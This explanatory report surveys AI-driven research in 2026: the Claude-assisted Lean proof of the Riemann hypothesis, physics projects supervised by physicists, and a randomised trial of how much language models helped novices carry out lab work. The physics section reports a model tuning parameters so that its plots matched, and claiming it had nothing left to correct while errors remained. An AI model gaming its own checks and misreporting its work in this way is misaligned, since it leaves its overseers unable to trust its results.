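where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The sum is a weighted count of the primes up to $y$, and the other terms subtract its expected value. Each zero with real part $\beta$ adds a wave to $G(y)$ whose height grows like $y^{\beta}$. If every zero is on the line, the waves together never exceed about $0.046\sqrt{y}$. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually cause much larger swings, since at $y = 10^{20}$ the number $y^{0.6}$ is already a hundred times $y^{0.5}$.

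*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. For sums of this kind, the proof establishes an upper bound only slightly above $\sqrt{y}$. The bound holds on ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, with $Y$ as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums above the bound somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
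3. Zeros come in pairs, $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so there is none on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The same argument proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

### What Alpöge guided and what Claude supplied

The first step is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in the late 1960s for a related problem about curves. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, counting repeated roots as often as they repeat. Building one that vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ points therefore proves that $N \le d/m$. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each point, there are at most 100 points. For a fixed degree, a higher multiplicity $m$ gives a stronger bound.

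Nobody knew what multiplicity should mean for the ordinary primes. A polynomial vanishes $m$ times at a point when it and its first $m-1$ derivatives are all zero there, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. It also proposed the chain's length, about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) calls this the decisive idea and dates the work from 6 October to 16 November.

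Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. He says he has little mastery of some of the theory used in the later steps. He mostly contributed a sense of direction. He had wanted to solve the problem since his student days and had recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. This partly fits Lee's view that people supply the hunches and agents do the labour, but the model came up with the idea Alpöge found most startling.

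An earlier attempt had far less human direction. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, while he mostly sent messages like "keep going". The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%.

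Only two of the sub-agents developed the key ideas. Another 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for new ideas without success, and the rest checked the work or helped to write it up. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens in total, an average of at most about half a million per sub-agent, which would fit in one context window.

### What Alpöge and Anthropic have not disclosed

By early December, neither Alpöge nor Anthropic had published how many agents worked on the November proof, how many tokens they wrote, what the harness stored between sessions or how many approaches failed. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says only that Alpöge used an internal AI model.

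If the agents wrote 30 tokens for every token of the finished proof, as in the first Fermat run, they wrote about 8 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from formalising a known proof, and discovering a new one could have taken far more.

Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell how much the agents' memory limits mattered. Alpöge worked on the problem for six weeks and may have provided the continuity that an agent loses when it restarts, or the agents may have managed well enough with their notes.

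### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released only the Lean code, in 175,187 files, because the prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the code is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves it, and that the proof is valid. Experts could read the statement carefully because it was already in Mathlib and is one line long.

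The proof checker con-leche checked all 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that he built con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year. He adds that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

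Volunteers then struggled to shorten the proof. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that automatically removing unused code could cut only about 8%, and that the result didn't compile. By 26 November the volunteers had removed about a fifth, but the day before, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had released a complete rewrite, made with Claude, in a readable and a compact edition. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the compact edition himself, and six separate checkers accepted it.

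The table uses the same rough estimate of 15 tokens per line as for the Fermat proof. The exact line counts for the original and trimmed versions come from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Tokens (estimate) | Million-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 | 263 million | 263 |
| After trimming by volunteers | 13,737,791 | 206 million | 206 |
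| Readable edition, code only | about 300,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 |
| Compact edition, code only | about 76,000 | 1.1 million | 1.1 |

At 10 to 20 tokens per line, the original proof would fill 175 to 350 context windows, and the compact edition available five days later would fill 0.8 to 1.5. The compact estimate may be too low, because people who want to save lines tend to write longer ones. These figures exclude Mathlib, which every version depends on.

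So the theorem did not require most of the original length. According to Jay, only 6.6% of the original was the final argument, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needs. Even that 6.6% is more than a million lines, 15 times as long as the entire compact edition.

As with the Fermat proof, working in pieces may have made the argument much longer than necessary. Small edits don't easily shorten it. Dehaye, a mathematician who was formalising related work, reports that more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition reduced the number of declarations behind the theorem by only 1.5%. He thinks small changes are no longer enough and a larger one is needed. That would probably require an overview of the whole argument, which is now much easier to get.

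### Thousands of problems with one prompt each

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October is better evidence of reliability than a single famous proof. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of those problems, about 9%.

A success rate of 9% is remarkable for research problems on which the model got almost no help. The model could have run for a long time after a single prompt, so its work may not have fit in one context window.

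The accuracy of the manuscripts is less certain. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says about 45% came with Lean code, which would be some 325 papers. OpenAI withdrew three of the other 400 or so because of a sign error. This is under 1%, but it counts only the errors found by then. By mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the Lean code for many of the 325 either.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with $n$ rows, both are sums of $n!$ products, and they differ only in the signs.

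The signs in the determinant make many terms cancel, so a computer can find it in about $n^3$ steps. The best known general method for the permanent takes about $n \times 2^n$. With 30 rows, that is 27,000 steps for the determinant and 32 billion for the permanent. The new theorem shows that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $n$. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both companies' proofs come with Lean versions.

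### Text or a fast verifier

These results fit the view that models succeed at theory because theory is text, but they also fit the view that models succeed wherever a program can quickly alert them to errors. Mathematics has both properties, so it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using mathematical results alone.

A formal verifier isn't always necessary to find a proof. Anthropic's August result on the zeros was a paper first, and the Lean version came later. But the sub-agents could quickly check their claims against zeros that mathematicians had already calculated. A formal check is still nearly indispensable for a proof as long as the original Riemann one, which contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier.

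Humans read long proofs much more slowly than AI models do. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

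This suggests that models can to some extent verify ordinary prose, even without Lean. The draft is between 0.6 and 1.3 million tokens long, depending on how much notation it contains, so a current model could take in most or all of it at once. A long context window helps here because an error on page 800 may come from misusing a definition from page 30.

Verification may also matter during training. Developers train models partly on tasks whose answers a program can check, so a model could be good at mathematics because it was trained with fast verifiers, even when it later works without one.

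The rejected machine-learning papers are evidence that working entirely in text is not enough for agents to succeed. Those projects consisted only of text and code, but they had no automatic check on whether the results answered the question. However, the agents ran on older models than the one behind the Riemann proof, which may also explain some of the difference.

### Deriving consequences and choosing a theory

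Theoretical physics includes work that is almost pure mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and is called "pure" because it leaves out the quarks the force acts on. Physicists had used it for about fifty years without a proof that its equations define a consistent mathematical object.

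A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in November. Its members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof builds. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, still open in late November, is to show that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

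Physicists already believed that the strong force follows Yang–Mills theory because of decades of measurements at particle accelerators, and they would have continued to believe it without the proof.

The difference between a theory and the thing it describes is even clearer for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Millennium problem about these equations to 8 September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. According to these results, a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe it close to a blow-up.

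Only measurement shows how well the equations work in practice. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. Engineers and forecasters already know from experience where they can trust their simulations.

The data needed to choose between theories may already exist. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier noticed that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, using observations that others had made long before. A model with no body could in principle have done the same, since the measurements were in the literature.

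General relativity also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value from a calculation with Newton's theory. A theorist could derive both numbers at a desk, but finding out which was right required observation, so astronomers travelled to photograph the eclipse of 1919. A model without equipment, or people to work for it, would have had to stop at the two predictions. The lack of a body is therefore a real limit in this part of theoretical physics. Human theorists had the same limit and relied on observers to overcome it.

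### Physicists who supervised a model through a project

About a year before these results, many physicists doubted that models could do even the calculations. 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025), a physics blog post, called doing theoretical physics by chatting with an AI much less plausible than programming that way. A more hopeful position paper from the same year, *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, argued that agents could speed up physics if they had the right tools and specialist knowledge. But it also described gaps in their physical intuition, their adherence to physical constraints and the reliability of their reasoning.

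In 2026 several physicists described using language models in their research. One team had worked out a simple formula for the behaviour of gluons and wanted a proof. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, the team started a new session, told ChatGPT what they had learned so far and let it run. ChatGPT proved the formula with a technique the physicists didn't know. The team then asked it to do the same research on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and it produced 110 pages.

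Those 110 pages are only about 74,000 tokens, so they fit easily in a context window. The bottleneck in such a case is more likely to be the physicists, who have to check whether the pages are right.

In Nguyen's *Physics Is All You Need*, a physicist supervised Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. The finished module has about 2,100 lines, which would take up a few per cent of a context window, but writing it took 57 sessions. Nguyen recorded 15 occasions that called for supervision, ten of which the agent resolved on its own. The new program agreed to within about 1% with an established program for the same calculation. This shows that the agent calculated the theory's predictions correctly, but telescope observations are needed to test whether galaxies cluster that way.

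Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had a weaker check on the model's work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation without touching a file himself. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. It went through more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times the length of an ordinary paper.

Schwartz found the model fast, but so sloppy that only an expert could judge its work. It had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreement. Once, when asked to double-check, it found nothing more to correct, although serious problems remained. The plots should have been a check on the calculation, but the model produced both, so it could make them agree. An agent that writes Lean can't adjust the proof checker in the same way. According to nanoscale's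 *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), Schwartz considered the model roughly equivalent to a second-year graduate student who never gets tired but needs close supervision.

In these three projects, the need for an expert seems to grow as the available checks on the model's work get weaker. But these are single cases with different models and tasks, and physicists are more likely to write about projects that worked. Opus 4.5 is also several versions old. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes Schwartz found, but he would still have needed some way to confirm that they had.

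### Physical modelling as the harder test

Physical modelling separates the two explanations better than mathematics does, because it consists of text and calculation but often has no quick way to check the results. For example, if a simulation of the atmosphere divides the air into cells ten kilometres wide, most clouds are smaller than a cell, so the modeller has to choose a formula for their average effect. Many formulas are mathematically consistent. A proof in Lean could show that a program solves the chosen equations, but not that the formula suits real clouds.

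A weather modeller can check a forecast against the weather within days. A climate modeller who uses a similar formula to predict the climate in 2060 can test it against past records, but has to wait decades to check the prediction itself. The two modellers do much the same reading, reasoning and programming. Language models should therefore do about equally well at both tasks if they succeed because the work is text, but better at weather if they need fast verifiers.

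There is little direct evidence from such a comparison yet. Schwartz's project, the rejected machine-learning papers and, more weakly, the TasteVal tasks with hidden scores suggest that the verifier matters a great deal. The claim in reply to the two limits, that neither a bounded context window nor the lack of a body keeps models from doing theory, therefore seems right, but it is too optimistic if it implies that models will do all theory as well as they now do mathematics.

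However, neither of the two limits causes this weakness. A climate modeller could not determine which formula is right just by having a larger context window or a robot arm. People who do this work also lack a fast verifier. They rely on judgement developed over years, and models may have less of it.

### Who chose the problems and who did the steering

One objection to counting these results as AI research is that people chose the problems. Riemann posed his hypothesis, computer scientists formulated VP ≠ VNP, and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used were already open questions. A famous problem already has a precise statement and general agreement that it is worth solving, but much of a theorist's skill is in finding questions that nobody has asked yet.

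This is a fair description of the evidence so far, but most mathematicians also spend much of their time on questions that other people posed. Models have also gone beyond their assigned tasks. In August, Claude was supposed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but instead found that combining two existing lines of work gave a better bound on the proportion of zeros. It checked 54 papers to see whether the result was new and offered to write it up. This is a modest example of a model choosing a problem. The work did not require a body, and the papers it needed could fit in a single context window.

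Others object that the models depended on human guidance. According to Torres, the science journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The August attempt seems to support the objection, since the model failed to prove the hypothesis when its only guide was a non-mathematician who encouraged it, but succeeded a few months later with a number theorist.

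But the guide was not the only thing that changed between August and November. Alpöge may have used a stronger model, and he could build on ideas that had appeared in the meantime. The one-prompt results also show that a model can solve hundreds of less famous open problems with hardly any steering. Guidance probably matters most for the hardest problems, where the work lasts longest and a wrong direction wastes the most effort, as one would expect from Lee's argument about continuity.

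### Proofs that nobody has read

When the Riemann proof appeared, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told Golden that he trusted the computer's check of the proof but did not yet understand the proof itself. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they become a worse proxy when machines can produce them without it. He suggests giving academic credit for original explanations too.

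In the September post, Tao raised a more practical worry, that a mostly AI-generated solution to a major problem could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further progress. People who struggle with a hard problem often invent methods that are useful elsewhere, and they have less reason to struggle once a machine has produced an answer.

An unread proof is still useful, however, because others can build on the theorem. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. One example is Robin's inequality. It says that for every whole number $n$ above 5,040, the sum $\sigma(n)$ of all the numbers that divide $n$ satisfies

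$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n$$

Mathematicians had already formalised a proof that this follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Within two days of Alpöge's release, volunteers had joined the two pieces of code without needing to understand the theta lifts, and the combined proof passed a full check.

Mathematicians have also begun to understand the proof better, partly with the help of the same kind of models. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with 250,000 for the first prose version. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide is unfinished and reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that it does not itself prove.

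The objection is strongest where nobody has checked whether the written argument and the formal proof agree. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be correct when the two proofs differ, but a reader who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no verifier has checked.

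## Hands-on laboratory skill: a randomised trial with 153 novices

In biology and chemistry, an experiment may work for one person and fail for another who follows the same written instructions. If the difference is a skill that nobody can put into words, a language model can't learn it from text or teach it through text. This argument from tacit knowledge gives a concrete reason why lacking a body might limit what a model can contribute to science.

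### Polanyi's argument

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that people know things they cannot put into words. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without knowing how, and may even have a wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, explains this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. Batters watch the ball while relying on their feel for the bat, and they miss if they look at the bat instead. People can usually describe what they attend to, but often not what they rely on.

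Polanyi thinks recognition works the same way. Doctors recognise diseases, and taxonomists recognise insects, from many small signs that they could not fully list. He says people can learn this only by practising under a teacher.

Teachers do pass on skills, but Polanyi argues that their instructions always leave a gap. The pupil has to close it by trying, and one who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not put into words.

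But Polanyi doesn't claim that tacit knowledge must stay tacit. In one experiment he describes, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. The right ones were easy to notice once someone had pointed them out. So an outside observer can sometimes describe knowledge that an expert can't put into words.

Language models may be useful observers of this kind. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), responses from novice tutors without access to the experts' tacit knowledge scored 0.84 points below the experts' on the study's scale. Training on the experts' own best explanations narrowed the gap to 0.43, and training on explanations that a model had drawn out in conversation closed it. Tutoring is verbal, though, so this result is only weak evidence about manual skills.

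Polanyi also held that all understanding is ultimately tacit, including the understanding of a written sentence. If models couldn't acquire any tacit knowledge in this broad sense, they should fail at mathematics too. An argument about embodiment therefore has to rest on the narrower kind of tacit knowledge that people gain by handling things.

### What published papers leave out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply Polanyi's idea to language models. They argue that models trained on scientific papers lack two kinds of knowledge that the papers omit. One is the tacit knowledge of laboratory practice, such as which reagents vary between suppliers. The other is knowledge of failures, which is missing because journals mostly publish what worked. Training on more papers would not help, since they have the same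 gaps. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where a system can use a proof checker to find its errors quickly.

Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that would replace the liquid electrolyte in a lithium battery. It has to let lithium ions through quickly and stay stable next to the electrodes. If a chemist asks a model for a promising candidate, the model will probably suggest one from the few families of material that dominate the literature, along with a published recipe and a high published conductivity.

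The papers may not mention that the recipe often produces an unwanted second material, or that the high conductivity came from the shape of the sample. Several groups may also have tried a related material and quietly dropped it.

Suppose the chemist makes the material and it conducts badly. The cause could be the synthesis, the boundaries between crystal grains, the electrical contacts or a wrong theory of how the ions move. An experienced researcher has some idea of which to check first. Bisht and colleagues expect a current AI system to dismiss the bad measurement as noise when it should revise the theory. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26%.

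Asking several models would not help much either. Bisht and colleagues had 12 models propose new hypotheses based on papers about materials. Ten proposals from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6.

The argument is convincing about what papers omit, but it treats knowledge that can't be written down the same as knowledge that just hasn't been. For example, a paper could report in one sentence that a supplier is unreliable. The table separates the two kinds, and its last column is an interpretation.

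| What the papers lack | Example | Could a model get it from records? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | A material that several groups tried and dropped | Yes, if someone records them |
| Unpublished working knowledge | An adjustment without which a recipe fails | Mostly |
| Trained perception | A curve whose shape looks wrong | Partly, from many labelled examples |
| Manual skill | Handling living cells without contaminating them | Hardly, since it takes practice |

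Only trained perception and manual skill are tacit in Polanyi's sense. Lee thinks agents lose unwritten hunches when they restart. These hunches are closest to trained perception, and they also occur in desk work.

### Learning from failed reactions

Ten years ago, chemists at Haverford College showed how useful recorded failures can be. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model (not a language model) on nearly 4,000 experiments to predict which combinations of ingredients would form crystals of a certain type. According to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), these included failures that the team had to transcribe from unpublished notes.

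The team then tried new reactions. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of those the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose.

This supports the diagnosis by Bisht and colleagues, because the useful information was in unpublished notebooks. But a program with no physical experience of lab work still chose better conditions than chemists with years of bench experience. For this task, a record of failures was more useful than the chemists' tacit knowledge. The study covered only one laboratory and one family of compounds, and people still had to carry out the reactions.

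Later research suggests that a fairly small number of failures can be enough. Bisht and colleagues describe a study by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, who took systematically varied data on chemical reactions and removed failures until the data looked like the published literature. The correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Toniato and colleagues had only 22 successful examples of a type of reaction. Ordinary training on these raised a model's accuracy from 52.9% to 54.9%, while training that also used 748 artificial failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, adding failures no longer helped. Failures seem to help most when successes are rare, as they often are at the start of a project.

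The obvious remedy is to record and share failures. The Haverford team put its reactions in a public database. Raber writes in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the team hoped other scientists would add their own. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would have to enter each hypothesis before testing it, so that failures could not disappear. They also want journals to accept negative results, and they want experienced researchers to annotate videos of laboratory work.

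However, a notebook contains only what the chemist thought worth noting. If humid weather ruined a reaction and nobody wrote down the humidity, no model can learn the cause from the notes. Machines that carry out the reactions can log such conditions automatically.

### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory experiments. Models already did well on written biology tests, and the researchers were concerned about biosecurity, so they wanted to know whether language models could also help an untrained person carry out dangerous work. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

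The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups could watch videos and read discussion forums but could not ask another person for help.

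The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When the trial began in June 2025, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions for reaching it. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

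### What the trial found

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Four people with models and five without them achieved this. The table's success rates for liquids, DNA, virus and RNA are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
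|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that models raised the success rate for any of these outcomes. It also did not show that they were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

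The secondary results look somewhat better for the models. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

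The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

Measuring liquids is probably the purest test of manual skill among the five tasks. Similar shares of both groups eventually succeeded, but the median successful participant needed five attempts with models and eight without. This suggests that written advice can speed up practice even if it can't replace it. A model can suggest what a beginner may be doing wrong, but the beginner still has to learn by trying again what Polanyi argued can't be put into words. However, one analysis found that the model group succeeded sooner, while another found no clear difference in timing.

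More than half of the beginners without a model or a teacher learned to grow cells in eight weeks, which also counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. People traditionally learn these skills from a mentor, so Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard.

The novices may have learned from videos. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Movement can convey something that a still picture or a description leaves out. In an example from Polanyi, the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about.

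Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

The context window probably mattered little here. Even the heaviest user generated only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, and people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their work.

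### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found it only partly true that the models knew enough biology and the beginners lacked the manual skill to use it. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks.

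They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task on which the model group did slightly worse. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which is desk work that a good model should be able to help with. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of these requests as correct. But many people had requested a mix of right and wrong materials. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method.

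Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Perfect technique would not have helped the other 31. The 41% may overestimate how often the whole group would have succeeded with a workable plan, because people who found one were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Practical difficulties were still common, since 17 people failed despite having a workable plan.

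The trial's low success rates are therefore partly due to bad advice, which is unrelated to the models' lack of a body. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better models could thus help beginners more, even if text conveys manual skill no better than before.

Models can already help beginners substantially when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a right answer. The novices still got most answers wrong, which fits the trouble participants in the laboratory trial had with planning.

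### Experts, newer models and live guidance

The trial is good evidence of how much mid-2025 models added for beginners beyond the text and videos already on the internet, but it can't show how much they would help a trained scientist. The effect could be larger for experts, because a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, whereas an experienced technician can discard bad suggestions and has the manual skill to use good ones. It could also be smaller, since experts have less to learn.

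No comparable hands-on trial with experienced staff or with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, called for both in a post for METR (2026). He wants such trials about every six months, because companies launched four new frontier models while this one ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, but Righetti thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He also expects trials with experts to be harder to design, since success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

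Live video guidance could also change the result, because it lets a model see what the user's hands are doing. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that researchers at Stanford and Princeton built. A small camera in a pair of glasses films the wearer's hands, and the display flashes a warning if the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. According to Scripps AI Enablement, the LabOS model detected over 90% of errors in laboratory videos it had not seen, more than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

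Such a system can correct a beginner at the moment of the mistake, as a mentor would, but it relies on a camera and can't measure how hard someone is pressing. Detecting errors in a video is also easier than teaching someone to stop making them, so finding out how much skill beginners gain would take a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, with half the beginners wearing the glasses.

### Deciding what to do next at the bench

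Experienced scientists also use tacit knowledge when they look at a result and decide on the next experiment. This needs trained perception and judgement more than dexterity. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on this skill with 20 decisions from the unpublished records of real laboratories. Each agent received the records up to a certain point and had to choose the next step. The researchers then compared its choice with what the laboratory had decided.

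GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The five agents together met 47% of the criteria about what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task closely resembles Bisht and colleagues' example of a curve that looks wrong to an expert. The agents had to compare graphs of DNA fragment sizes in several samples. All five chose a sample with a slightly higher typical size and overlooked a broad bulge in its curve, which showed that some of the DNA was still uncut. The laboratory had chosen a sample with a clean curve.

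Reilly and colleagues then added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to judge each curve as a whole, and it made the same choice as the laboratory. They tried similar hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and the model got all four right. None of the hints contained new biology, so the model apparently had the knowledge it needed but had not applied it.

These results need some caution because Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once, and another competent laboratory might have made different decisions. Their company, Gamow Labs, also offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models need them.

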